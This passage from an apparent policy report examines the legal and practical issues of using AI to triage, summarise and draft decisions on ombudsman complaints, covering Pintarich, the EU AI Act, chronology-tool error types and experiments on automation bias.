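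Delegation is therefore normal, and nobody expects the ombudsman to read 37,000 complaints personally. But the law provides for delegation to officers, and a computer program is not an officer. PHSO could argue that a person made the decision by setting the program's rules, and that the software only carries them out. That argument is reasonable for a check with one right answer, such as whether the form has a name on it. It is much weaker if a language model has to interpret the trust's letter offering a meeting, because nobody at PHSO has considered that letter.

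The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. The ombudsman legislation has no equivalent provision. This does not prove that automated closure would be unlawful, but a court could reasonably infer that Parliament expected people to use the discretion. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to make sure that the law authorises automation and to be careful about automating discretion. This advice appears in its guide on automated decision-making, which was updated in 2025 after the Robodebt scandal over automated welfare debts.

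Even an authorised person can use a discretion unlawfully by "fettering" it, which means following a rule so rigidly that she never considers an exception. For example, complaints have a 12-month time limit, but the 1967 Act allows the ombudsman to accept a late complaint in special circumstances. A program that closed every late complaint would apply the law wrongly even if it compared the dates correctly, because it would not check for circumstances such as the complainant having spent the year in hospital. A caseworker who has the power to override a score but treats it as final also fetters her discretion.

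A decision-maker must also take account of the evidence that the law makes relevant. She may rely on a summary, but her decision can be invalid if the summary leaves out some of that evidence. The High Court of Australia ruled on such an omission in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), long before AI summaries existed. Officials had briefed a minister on a land claim and left out a mining company's submissions about how the claim would affect its uranium deposit. The minister did not know about the submissions, but the court still held that he had failed to consider something he was bound to consider.

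An AI chronology that left out the 23:40 readings would create a similar risk. The reviewing court would ask whether the caseworker had to consider those readings, and the software's omission would be no defence. The Australian ruling would not bind an English court, and not every missing entry would matter, but the observation chart is central to Joan's complaint, so leaving out readings from it would be hard to excuse.

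The same principles allow a caseworker to sign reasons that someone else drafted, just as ministers have long signed reasons drafted by officials. But she must have reached the conclusion herself, and the reasons must be the ones she acted on. If she gives a language model only the outcome "not upheld", it will produce plausible reasons for that outcome, which may have nothing to do with her own.

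### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, spoke to Pintarich about paying and typed details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter the system produced. The letter stated that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 if paid by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

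The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion. The tax office had sent a letter, but Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich time to pay the underlying tax. He had never considered cancelling so much interest because he mistakenly believed that he had no authority to do so.

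Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought that the traditional expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter by saying they had been thinking something else. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much human and automated decision-making now depend on each other.

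The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Its commentator thought the argument over whether there had been a decision did not help with practical tax administration. The case remains a strong authority in Australia, although it concerned one power under one tax law. English courts may consider it but do not have to follow it.

If the majority's test applied to Joan's closure email, PHSO would not have made a decision, because nobody there had reached a conclusion about her complaint. This could help her, since PHSO would still have to decide whether to investigate. It could also hurt her, because judicial review is normally a challenge to a decision, and PHSO might say there was none. Someone who received an acceptance generated by mistake would be worse off still, since PHSO could withdraw it for the same reason. Under Kerr's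 test, the email would count as a decision, and Joan could ask a court to set it aside as unlawful.

The chronology causes less difficulty. A caseworker who relies on it and gets the time of the doctor's visit wrong by six hours has still reached a conclusion. She has therefore made a decision, though it may be open to challenge.

The draft reasons are close to the facts of Pintarich. Suppose the caseworker meant to uphold the complaint, but the software produced a report rejecting it and she sent it unread. On the majority's test, there would be no decision to reject it. If she had simply agreed with the software's recommendation, there probably would be one. In Pintarich itself, after the disputed letter, Celantano wrote a memorandum recommending how to deal with the interest, and a senior officer approved it. The courts treated that approval as a decision without examining how long the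 officer spent on it. The mental-process test can therefore identify a letter that nobody intended, but it gives little protection against a person who agrees with a recommendation too readily.

### Which bodies the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates software according to its risk. A "high-risk" system is legal, but its provider must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside the courts).

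The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these words. They are a consultation draft. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The draft lists ombudsmen as an example of alternative dispute resolution, but point 8(a) covers them only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The outcome need only bind one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. An EU equivalent of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service would therefore probably be covered, because its final decisions bind the firm if the consumer accepts them. An equivalent of PHSO would not be, because its recommendations are not binding. The rules on AI would then be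 stricter for a dispute over a bank charge than for a complaint about a death from sepsis.

This test has some logic, since a binding ruling, unlike a recommendation, changes legal rights. But it leaves out how much weight public bodies and complainants give to non-binding findings.

Tribunals that exercise judicial functions count as judicial authorities under point 8(a) of the Act, but administrative bodies such as data protection regulators do not, even though they also decide cases. Point 7(c) separately covers AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications and related complaints.

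### Where preparation ends under the AI Act

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the software is for. Human oversight is also one of the duties that the Act attaches to high-risk systems, so providing it cannot exempt a system from those duties. Data protection law takes almost the opposite approach, because meaningful involvement by a person takes a decision outside its special rules on automated decisions.

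Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The software must fit at least one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves work that a human has already finished, it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or it performs a preparatory task before an assessment. Software that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. However, providers assess their own systems and could judge them too generously.

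Suppose Joan had complained to an EU ombudsman whose decisions were binding. A tool that sorted her complaint into the category "hospital care" or flagged an incomplete form would probably be exempt. A tool that recommended whether the complaint was admissible would not be exempt, "even if this is later reviewed by court staff", unless it made only technical checks. The software that closes her complaint would be high-risk, because it goes further than recommending, and deciding whether the trust's letter was a final reply requires interpretation as well as technical checks.

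The Act is less clear about a severity score that only moves Joan up or down the queue. The Commission places tools that assign cases to judges by workload or specialism outside point 8(a). But it says that scoring or ranking information is unlikely to be a narrow procedural task, and a severity score requires some judgement about the facts. If the software also predicted whether she would be a persistent or unreliable complainant, it would be profiling her, and no exemption would be available.

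The Commission treats chronologies more leniently. One of its examples is a system that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence and cites its sources. Such a system falls outside point 8(a), so it needs no exemption, provided that it does not analyse or evaluate the material or draw conclusions from it.

That condition is difficult to meet with real medical files. A nurse's note might time the doctor's visit at 06:15, while the doctor's own note, written later, gives 00:15. A tool that picks one time, instead of listing both with links, has decided a disputed fact rather than organised the evidence. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that software is likely to be high-risk if it resolves an ambiguity or assigns a meaning to its sources. Leaving events out is harder to classify, since every chronology omits something, but dropping the 23:40 readings in effect treats them as unimportant.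 The Commission's example works best for a tool that shows conflicting entries and lets the caseworker see what it has left out.

The distinction is clearest in drafting, where a system that analyses the facts and submissions, finds the relevant law and generates the reasoning is high-risk. Software that only polishes the style of a decision a judge has already written is exempt. So is software that compares a finished draft with the case file and lists the factual points it omits, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. Such a tool could alert Joan's caseworker to the 23:40 readings after the caseworker had formed her own view, and it would face lighter rules than one that wrote her reasons.

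Suppliers cannot avoid the Act by dividing a product into harmless parts. The Commission describes a package for repetitive court cases that extracts facts from each claim, searches for similar decisions and drafts text for the ruling. The fact extraction alone could be exempt, but the whole package is high-risk because its combined output can influence the decision. Similarly, an AI chronology could lose its lenient treatment once it feeds directly into an AI draft. A public body therefore needs to know how its tools connect as well as what each one does.

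Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. These requirements make real oversight possible but do not guarantee it. Article 14 does not require a caseworker to read the original records whenever she uses an AI draft, although judges in England and Wales must do so under their own guidance.

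None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Systems already in service by that date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but it is unclear how the delay affects public authorities (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

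### The tests applied to Joan's complaint

| Legal test | Score that closes the complaint | Chronology | Draft reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless an exception applies, if the effect on Joan is significant | Probably not a decision | May be a decision if staff almost always follow the draft |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Allowed with safeguards; tighter rules for health data | Human decision if the caseworker judges the case with enough information | Depends on what she does before signing |
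| UK administrative law | Doubtful without statutory authority | Lawful unless it hides something she must consider | Lawful if the conclusion and reasons are hers |
| *Pintarich* majority | No decision | Decision, though open to challenge | Decision if she agreed with the result |
| AI Act, binding schemes only | High-risk | Outside point 8(a) if it draws no conclusions | High-risk |

Although UK data protection law now permits automated closure with safeguards, it does not give a public body a power that the body's own legislation withholds. PHSO has promised to put those safeguards in place before automating triage, but it would also need to show that software can lawfully use, or avoid using, the discretion that Parliament gave to the ombudsman.

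### A right to have a human look again

EU consumer law deals with refusals at intake more directly. Under a 2025 amendment to the EU directive on alternative dispute resolution for consumers, a scheme that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties, who then have the right to ask for a human review of the outcome. The European Commission explains that decision-making includes steps that influence whether the scheme takes the dispute, but not purely administrative or technical tasks.

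The rule applies to simple programs as well as AI, so a scheme could not avoid it by replacing a language model with a date filter. It also makes it unnecessary to settle whether turning a case away counts as a decision. However, the rule covers only consumer disputes, so it would not apply to a complaint about NHS-style hospital care. Like PHSO's review on request, it helps only people who realise that something may have gone wrong.

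## How tools that sort, summarise and date documents work, and how they fail

A caseworker can weigh only the evidence she sees, and a tool that prepares the file largely determines what she sees first. Suppose the hospital trust answers PHSO's request for Derek Pickering's records with a single 400-page PDF of typed letters, printed blood results, emails, a handwritten observation chart and some pages that a clerk scanned twice. To turn this into a chronology, software has to recognise the text, split the PDF into documents, classify them, remove duplicates, extract events and dates, resolve vague dates, merge overlapping accounts, put everything in order and link each entry to a page. Some systems do these steps one at a time, using written rules for some steps and a language model for others. Other systems have a language model do most of the work at once.

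### From a scanned bundle to a dated list

Text recognition turns the picture of a page into words that a computer can search. The software is trained on many examples of letter shapes, and it is much more accurate with print than with handwriting. A nurse's handwritten "23:40" may come out as "23:10" or be missing from the text.

The tool must then find where each document ends and the next begins, which researchers call page stream segmentation. A written rule might start a new document at every letterhead. In *RICoT* (2026), a language model reads the pages in order and carries forward a short record of what it has read. On part of a test collection, it scored 0.915 for finding the breaks between documents and 0.847 for recovering whole documents, which is harder because both ends have to be right. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system gives wrong answers or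 misses right ones. *Khondo* (2026), a test built from Bangladeshi government forms, covers packets whose pages may be out of order or mixed with pages from other documents.

If the tool treats the second page of Derek's observation chart as part of the preceding letter, it may file the readings as correspondence and give them the letter's date. *Large Language Models for Page Stream Segmentation* (2024) warns that splitting pages into documents incorrectly can make later classification and extraction impossible.

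Classifying means labelling each document, for example as a chart, a letter or a blood result. Keyword rules can do much of this, and language models can do well when the labels are narrow and clear. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), a locally hosted model identified the types of drug or other substance in US child maltreatment investigations. Experts reviewed 900 cases, and for several types of substance between 92% and 100% of the model's labels were correct. This measure, called precision, does not count substances the model missed.

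Simple rules can remove exact duplicates. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, calculated a code from the exact text of each of 45 contracts, and matching codes showed that only 41 were different. This method would miss duplicates in Derek's file if text recognition read two scans of the same page slightly differently. Looser matching would catch those pages but could also discard the copy of a letter on which a doctor had written the time of his visit.

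Rules and language models are good at different parts of extracting dates. Zhyrko and colleagues tested both on the 41 contracts. A rule-based system built around HeidelTime, a program that recognises written dates, pinned down 486 dates, while a language model pinned down 95. The model was better at finding how dates relate to each other, as in "within 30 days of the effective date". It found 92 such connections and the rules found 11, but only ten of the model's and nine of the rules' were precise enough to calculate with. When the researchers audited those, three of the model's and one of the rules' were correct.

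A tool can't date a phrase such as "the following Tuesday" without a day to count from. If Joan writes that Derek went into hospital on Thursday and the matron promised to ring "the following Tuesday", a reader counts from that Thursday. HeidelTime resolves incomplete dates against the date of the document, which may be weeks after the events it describes. When Zhyrko and colleagues used one default date for their whole collection, the program put a date from a 1984 document in 2020. They then switched to the earliest full date in each document. If Joan's letter opened with Derek's 1950s date of birth, that rule would put the matron's call in the 1950s too.

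A language model can use the surrounding sentences to date an event, but it can still guess wrong, so it helps if the tool shows how certain each date is. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had a model label each event in a hospital discharge summary as exact, approximate, before admission or indeterminate. Only a date written in the text counts as exact. With similar labels, a caseworker could check the approximate entries first.

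Once the dates are settled, ordinary code is safer than a language model for the arithmetic. Zhyrko and colleagues gave language models seven questions from UK employment appeals about whether a claim had met its deadline. In two of its seven answers, GPT-5.4 gave a verdict that contradicted its own working. Three GPT models did so in six of 21 answers, each time saying that a late claim was on time. Code that applied the rules to facts checked by people matched the tribunal on six of the seven questions.

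The researchers then shifted the dates to create 427 variations and tested a combined method, in which a small model found the facts and code did the calculation. Where the combined method and the same model working alone both gave an answer, the combined method was right 90.2% of the time and the model alone 61.2%. But the combined method gave no answer in a third of the variations, and if those count as errors, it did slightly worse overall than the model alone.

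Merging combines several accounts of the same event into one entry. It usually needs a language model, because a nurse's "Dr Shah attended" and a doctor's "reviewed patient" have no words in common. Long files make this harder. Cancer patients at specialist centres can have hundreds of notes, and *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text* identifies input length as a major constraint on language models. A tool that processes a file in pieces may fail to connect a note in one piece with a chart in another.

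Code can sort the entries easily if each has a date. Language models can also order events well. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on sets of four events from Chinese civil cases, and the model ordered 98.4% of the sets correctly. It was right only about 85% of the time when asked which events fell closest to a given event or between two given events. Those questions are closer to the one Joan's caseworker needs answered, which is what happened between 23:40 and 06:15. Derek's records would also be harder to work with than the court judgments in the test, because judgments mostly tell events in order already and the test used dates rather than times of day.

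Finally, each entry needs a link to its source page. Code can store the page number with the text from the start. If a language model supplies the reference instead, it may get it wrong, although a short program can check whether the quoted words appear on the page.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example from Derek's file | What the linked page would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entry | "02:00, doctor telephoned the ward", when nobody did | The page mentions no call |
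| Wrong date | Doctor's review at 00:15 instead of 06:15 | The right time, if the page is legible |
| Merged events | Nurses' checks at 21:00 and 23:40 become one | The mistake, but only if the entry links to both checks |
| Lost attribution | "Staff acted promptly", listed as a fact | The trust made the claim |
| Omission | No entry for the 23:40 readings | Nothing, because there is no link |

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted errors in summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. A 2023 version of GPT-4 condensed doctors' notes of about 800 words to about 235, and emergency doctors checked the summaries against the notes. They found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, invented information in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. A third had no errors.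 Newer models may well do better.

Many of the inventions, 15 in all, filled blanks where identifying details had been removed from the notes. The model gave one patient with a migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". Complaint files also contain redactions, which a tool could fill in the same way. Most of the errors were minor, and a doctor rated their potential for harm at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Three errors, the invented stroke and two omissions, could have led to permanent harm.

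Attribution is easy to lose in a summary because dropping phrases such as "she believes" saves words. In the 31 AI summaries covered by *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, some drugs that a doctor had only considered giving appeared as drugs given. Two summaries also listed events in the wrong order. One system that Zhyrko and colleagues tested gave a dismissal date that the claimant had argued for and the tribunal had rejected. An error like this could also favour Joan, if a summary stated as fact her belief that no doctor came for hours.

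Models can also make mechanical errors when they build timelines. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-22MCTS* (2025) describes timelines with missing times, repeated events, and events entered in the time column. A simple program can catch most of these errors before a caseworker opens the file.

### Why omissions are harder to find

If the chronology includes the doctor's 02:00 telephone call, which never took place, the caseworker can follow the link, find no call on the page and delete the entry. If the chronology leaves out the 23:40 readings, she has no link to follow. To notice the omission, she would have to read the whole file, because any page the chronology does not cite could matter.

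A caseworker can therefore find inventions by checking each entry in the chronology, but to find omissions she has to read the whole file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. An experienced caseworker might notice that a very sick man had no readings overnight and look for them. She would be much less likely to notice that a second telephone call was missing, because she would have no reason to expect one.

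In a small trial by Zhyrko and colleagues, a legal professional checked their tool's output on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 entries were correct, but six legally relevant dates were missing, and the tool's own check for missing dates flagged only two of them. The unflagged omissions included dates with only a month and year, a second event on a date already listed, and a date with the month in Dutch. Checking the 18 entries against their sources would not have revealed these omissions. The trial was too small to establish an error rate.

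A second AI system may not catch what the first one leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original text and a copy with parts deleted, and the models did poorly at identifying what was missing. The results may not carry over to newer models, or to case files, since the test used poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes. The paper attributes this to the systems looking for text to cite as evidence, when an omission "leaves nothing to point at". A panel that rechecked suspected errors upheld 24.6% of the suspected inventions but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, so omissions seem hard to confirm as well as to find.

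Asking a model about specific items helps it find omissions. A model that struggles with "what is missing?" may be able to answer "does the chronology include readings from late on Saturday night?" When researchers used software to search for better instructions for the AI checker, the best-performing version had it work through a list. But a checker working from a list finds only the omissions that somebody thought of in advance.

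Automated checkers can also raise too many false alarms. The one that Zhang and colleagues used flagged 262 possible errors in 52 summaries, and human reviewers upheld 39 of the 262. A caseworker who finds that most of the warnings are false may stop reading them.

### How small omission rates add up

Suppose a hypothetical tool captures each event in a file with probability 0.95, and that missing one event does not make it more likely to miss another. Three events decide Joan's complaint: the readings at 23:40, a nurse's call for a doctor ten minutes later, and the doctor's review at 06:15. The chance that all three appear in the chronology is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. In about one such file in seven, the tool would miss at least one of them. To reduce that to one in a hundred, it would have to capture each event with a probability of about 0.997.

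The result changes if the tool tends to miss events together. Suppose all three events are on one handwritten page, which text recognition either reads in full or misses entirely. With the same 0.95 chance of finding each event, only one file in 20 would be incomplete. But that file would lack all three events, and the caseworker would have little reason to suspect that anything had happened that night.

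Clustered misses do more damage if the decisive events tend to be handwritten. Suppose a fifth of all events are in handwritten notes, and the tool captures 79% of those and 99% of the rest. The supplier could truthfully advertise that it captures 95% of events overall. But if a file's three decisive events are all handwritten, the chance of capturing all three is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 49%, assuming the misses are otherwise independent. The tool would therefore miss at least one decisive event in about half of such files. If a ward writes its night-time observations by hand, complaints about care at night would be affected most.

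### Choices within a chronology

Even a tool that missed nothing would need a starting point. The trust might start with Derek's admission on Thursday, but if a GP had sent him home the week before, Joan might start there.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an event. Zhang and colleagues turn their timelines into summaries about a third shorter than the original documents, following instructions that two clinicians wrote. The instructions leave out vital signs and normal examination findings to reduce routine detail. That may suit a psychiatric history, although the researchers accept that it can remove changes in a patient's mood. In Derek's case, the 23:40 readings are vital signs, so following the same instruction would delete the most important line in the chronology.

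Joan's complaint is also about something that did not happen. Nurses don't make hourly notes through the night that a doctor still hasn't come, so a tool that lists events will show the wait only as a gap between two entries.

Dating an event can involve judgement too. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) includes a patient who had lost 10 kg over two months. Depending on the rule used, the weight loss could be dated to when it began or to his arrival in hospital, as part of his history, and two models dated it differently.

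Legal time limits raise the same difficulty. PHSO's 12-month limit runs from when Joan learned about the problem, which could be the weekend Derek died, the day she read his notes or the day a friend who is a nurse explained them to her. The hospital's records may not contain any of these dates. Zhyrko and colleagues found that their system's main difficulty was choosing which event starts a period. When the system found conflicting candidates, it presented them to a person to choose from.

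### Tests on care and court records

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency. Most families there have a plan with activities such as mediation, and caseworkers write notes throughout the case. To protect the data, the researchers used a small model they could run locally, Llama 3.1, on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. The model summarised each note, then classified whether the summary showed progress on a planned activity. One researcher also read every note and judged whether it showed progress, consulting agency staff about unclear ones.

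The model missed between 13% and 15% of the relevant notes. It also marked 27% of irrelevant notes as relevant in short cases, and 47% in cases that lasted roughly eight months to a year. Its agreement with the human reader, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.604 for the short cases and 0.402 for the longer ones. A tool like this would therefore be least reliable on the long files that caseworkers most need help with.

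Some misses occurred because the model lacked local knowledge. One note gave a hospital's initials and mentioned a "Form 1", and the model did not connect either with mental health treatment. In other cases the right answer was uncertain. In one, a caseworker had reluctantly become the go-between for two separated parents, and agency staff could see arguments for and against counting this as progress on "mediation".

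Zhang and colleagues tested timelines more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15,891 dated events from 52 discharge summaries. A review with two psychiatric clinicians led to 629 corrections, an error rate of about 4%, or about 12 errors in an average timeline of 306 entries. Each timeline came from a single document, so the system never had to reconcile a nurse's account with a doctor's.

An AI checker gave Gemini full marks for completeness, but by a separate measure its list of events included only about 81% of the source's medical concepts. Some of the missing concepts were probably trivial, but the gap is a reason to distrust a completeness score from another AI system. Public bodies that want to keep files on their own computers may also get weaker results. Of five tested models suitable for local use, the best scored 0.80 (F1) for dating events, even when given the correct list of events.

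*LexChronos* (Tummepalli and Anish, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.875 for extracting timelines from artificial judgments in the style of India's Supreme Court. Two language models invented 2,000 timelines and then wrote a judgment around each one. Real case files contain irrelevant pages and unplanned contradictions, so the score probably overstates how well the system would perform on them.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether a summary changes when only the person's gender does. Rickman took descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used more words about physical and mental health for men, and used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times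 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's, based on the same notes, referred to "subsequent health complications".

Rickman then checked whether the models were inventing conditions for one gender or omitting them for the other. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 inventions out of 1,599,264 possible cases, so the gender differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from omissions. This is consistent with the 42% that Williams and colleagues found, because they counted summaries with any invention, including follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged.

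Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024 and the notes were at most 500 words long, so current products may behave differently on full case files. But a caseworker would struggle to notice this kind of bias in any product. The woman did have "health complications", and following a link to her notes would confirm it. The difference shows up only when someone compares summaries of the same notes with the gender changed. Rickman published the code for this test, so a public body could run it on its own files before buying a tool.

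## Experiments on people who decide with AI help

A wrong time in a chronology does little harm if the caseworker corrects it. To find out how often people correct such mistakes, researchers give them advice on a decision, then vary whether the advice is right, where it comes from or how it looks on the screen. They count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. A caseworker on Joan Pickering's complaint would show algorithm aversion if she ignored a correct time for the doctor's review because a computer supplied it.

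### Scores, predictions and stereotypes

The earlier experiments mostly tested a single score or prediction. Some US courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again. The judge still makes the final decision, but *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) noted that very little research had looked at how the scores affected it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public played the part of officials. In one of the two settings, they decided whether defendants should go free before trial. That decision involves more than risk, because jailing someone who has not been convicted is a serious harm in itself. Participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything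 else. Black defendants were more likely to have high scores, so this shift made decisions more racially unequal. Participants did not seem to realise that their thinking had changed, according to the US trade magazine Government Technology.

This differs from automation bias because it can happen even when the score is accurate. If PHSO's software scored the severity of the harm in Joan's complaint, the caseworker might give less weight to factors it didn't score, such as whether other families had complained about the same ward. A manager who checked only how often staff overrode wrong scores would not notice this change. But Green and Chen's participants had no training in the decision, and an experienced caseworker may have firmer views about what matters.

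Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. This is evidence against special deference to machines in that task, but participants may still have deferred too much to both sources.

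In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers call this selective adherence. It would be hard to detect in an office, because a caseworker who follows some recommendations and rejects others seems to be using her own judgement.

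Civil servants in a third study showed neither selective adherence nor automation bias, so the evidence for selective adherence comes from members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

Police officers in another Dutch experiment trusted AI advice more if it matched their own professional judgement. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers chose which of two places to go to to cut off the suspect's escape, and a mock AI system recommended one. For the robbery, officers interviewed beforehand had said that offenders nearly always flee by motorway, so advice to go to the place near the motorway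 counted as matching officers' judgement.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged about 5.3 for recommendations that matched the officer's own judgement and 4.9 for those that did not. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, although this was only a correlation. Selten and colleagues see confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, as a bigger risk for frontline staff than automation bias.

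The researchers have better evidence for the first half of that claim than for the second. They did not score the officers' choices as right or wrong, and they left the group that received no advice out of the analysis, so the results do not show how many officers changed their minds because of the AI. Trusting advice that fits years of experience may also be sensible, but it becomes dangerous when that experience is misleading. For example, a caseworker who has turned down ten complaints about slow doctors may accept "do not uphold" on the eleventh without opening the observation chart.

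### A language model that checks court papers

An experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles is closer to what ombudsmen are planning. If a person does not respond to a claim, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a contest. Court staff must check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement.

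Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to help with this work. For each requirement, the model picks out quotations and tables from the case papers, and code checks that they appear there. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why, and links to the highlighted passages.

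The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with files averaging about 55 pages, and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with answers that trained research assistants had agreed on by majority.

With the assistant, average accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, and the time per requirement fell from roughly 49 seconds to 37. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each requirement.

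| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved and within the time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance owed proved | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address proved | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration included | 97 | 98 | 99 |
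| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90 | 93 | 91 |

The improvements were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact. A caseworker who needs to know when a doctor first saw Derek Pickering has a similar task. But the Los Angeles experiment included no task like deciding whether a wait of more than six hours was reasonable.

Much of the improvement came from students with the assistant rejecting fewer sound claims, which helps the companies rather than the debtors. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a claim that the court should have refused outright. Students without the assistant refused eight of them, and students with it refused nine. The assistant made more difference where a company had asked for too much money. Students who used it caught 17 of 18 such requests, while students working alone caught 11. But students with the assistant caught only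 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, one fewer than those without it. Differences of one or two cases could easily be due to chance.

Students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. They showed some automation bias, accepting wrong recommendations where students working alone had decided correctly, but this reduced accuracy by less than the correct recommendations raised it. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Based on accuracy alone, a court might conclude that a human reviewer adds little, and it would need another reason to keep one, such as who has the legal power to decide.

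Ombudsmen are more interested in summaries than in this kind of checklist, but the evidence for summaries is weaker. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students read legal complaints with the help of AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone did not speed up the students or improve their work. In another experiment they describe, 59 law students drafted legal documents with GPT-4 and finished much sooner, but the quality hardly changed. Both experiments measured speed and quality, so they do not show whether an AI summary or draft leads people to a different verdict.

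The participants in all three experiments were law students. They know how to read legal documents, but a caseworker who has handled hundreds of complaints might spot errors the students would miss, or might have stopped looking for errors.

### Explanations, source links and deciding first

The experiments give little support for the assumption, common in public bodies, that staff will judge a recommendation better if the software explains it. In the Dutch police study, a short explanation such as "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway" had no statistically significant effect on trust. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger study might detect a small effect, but doubt that it would matter in practice.

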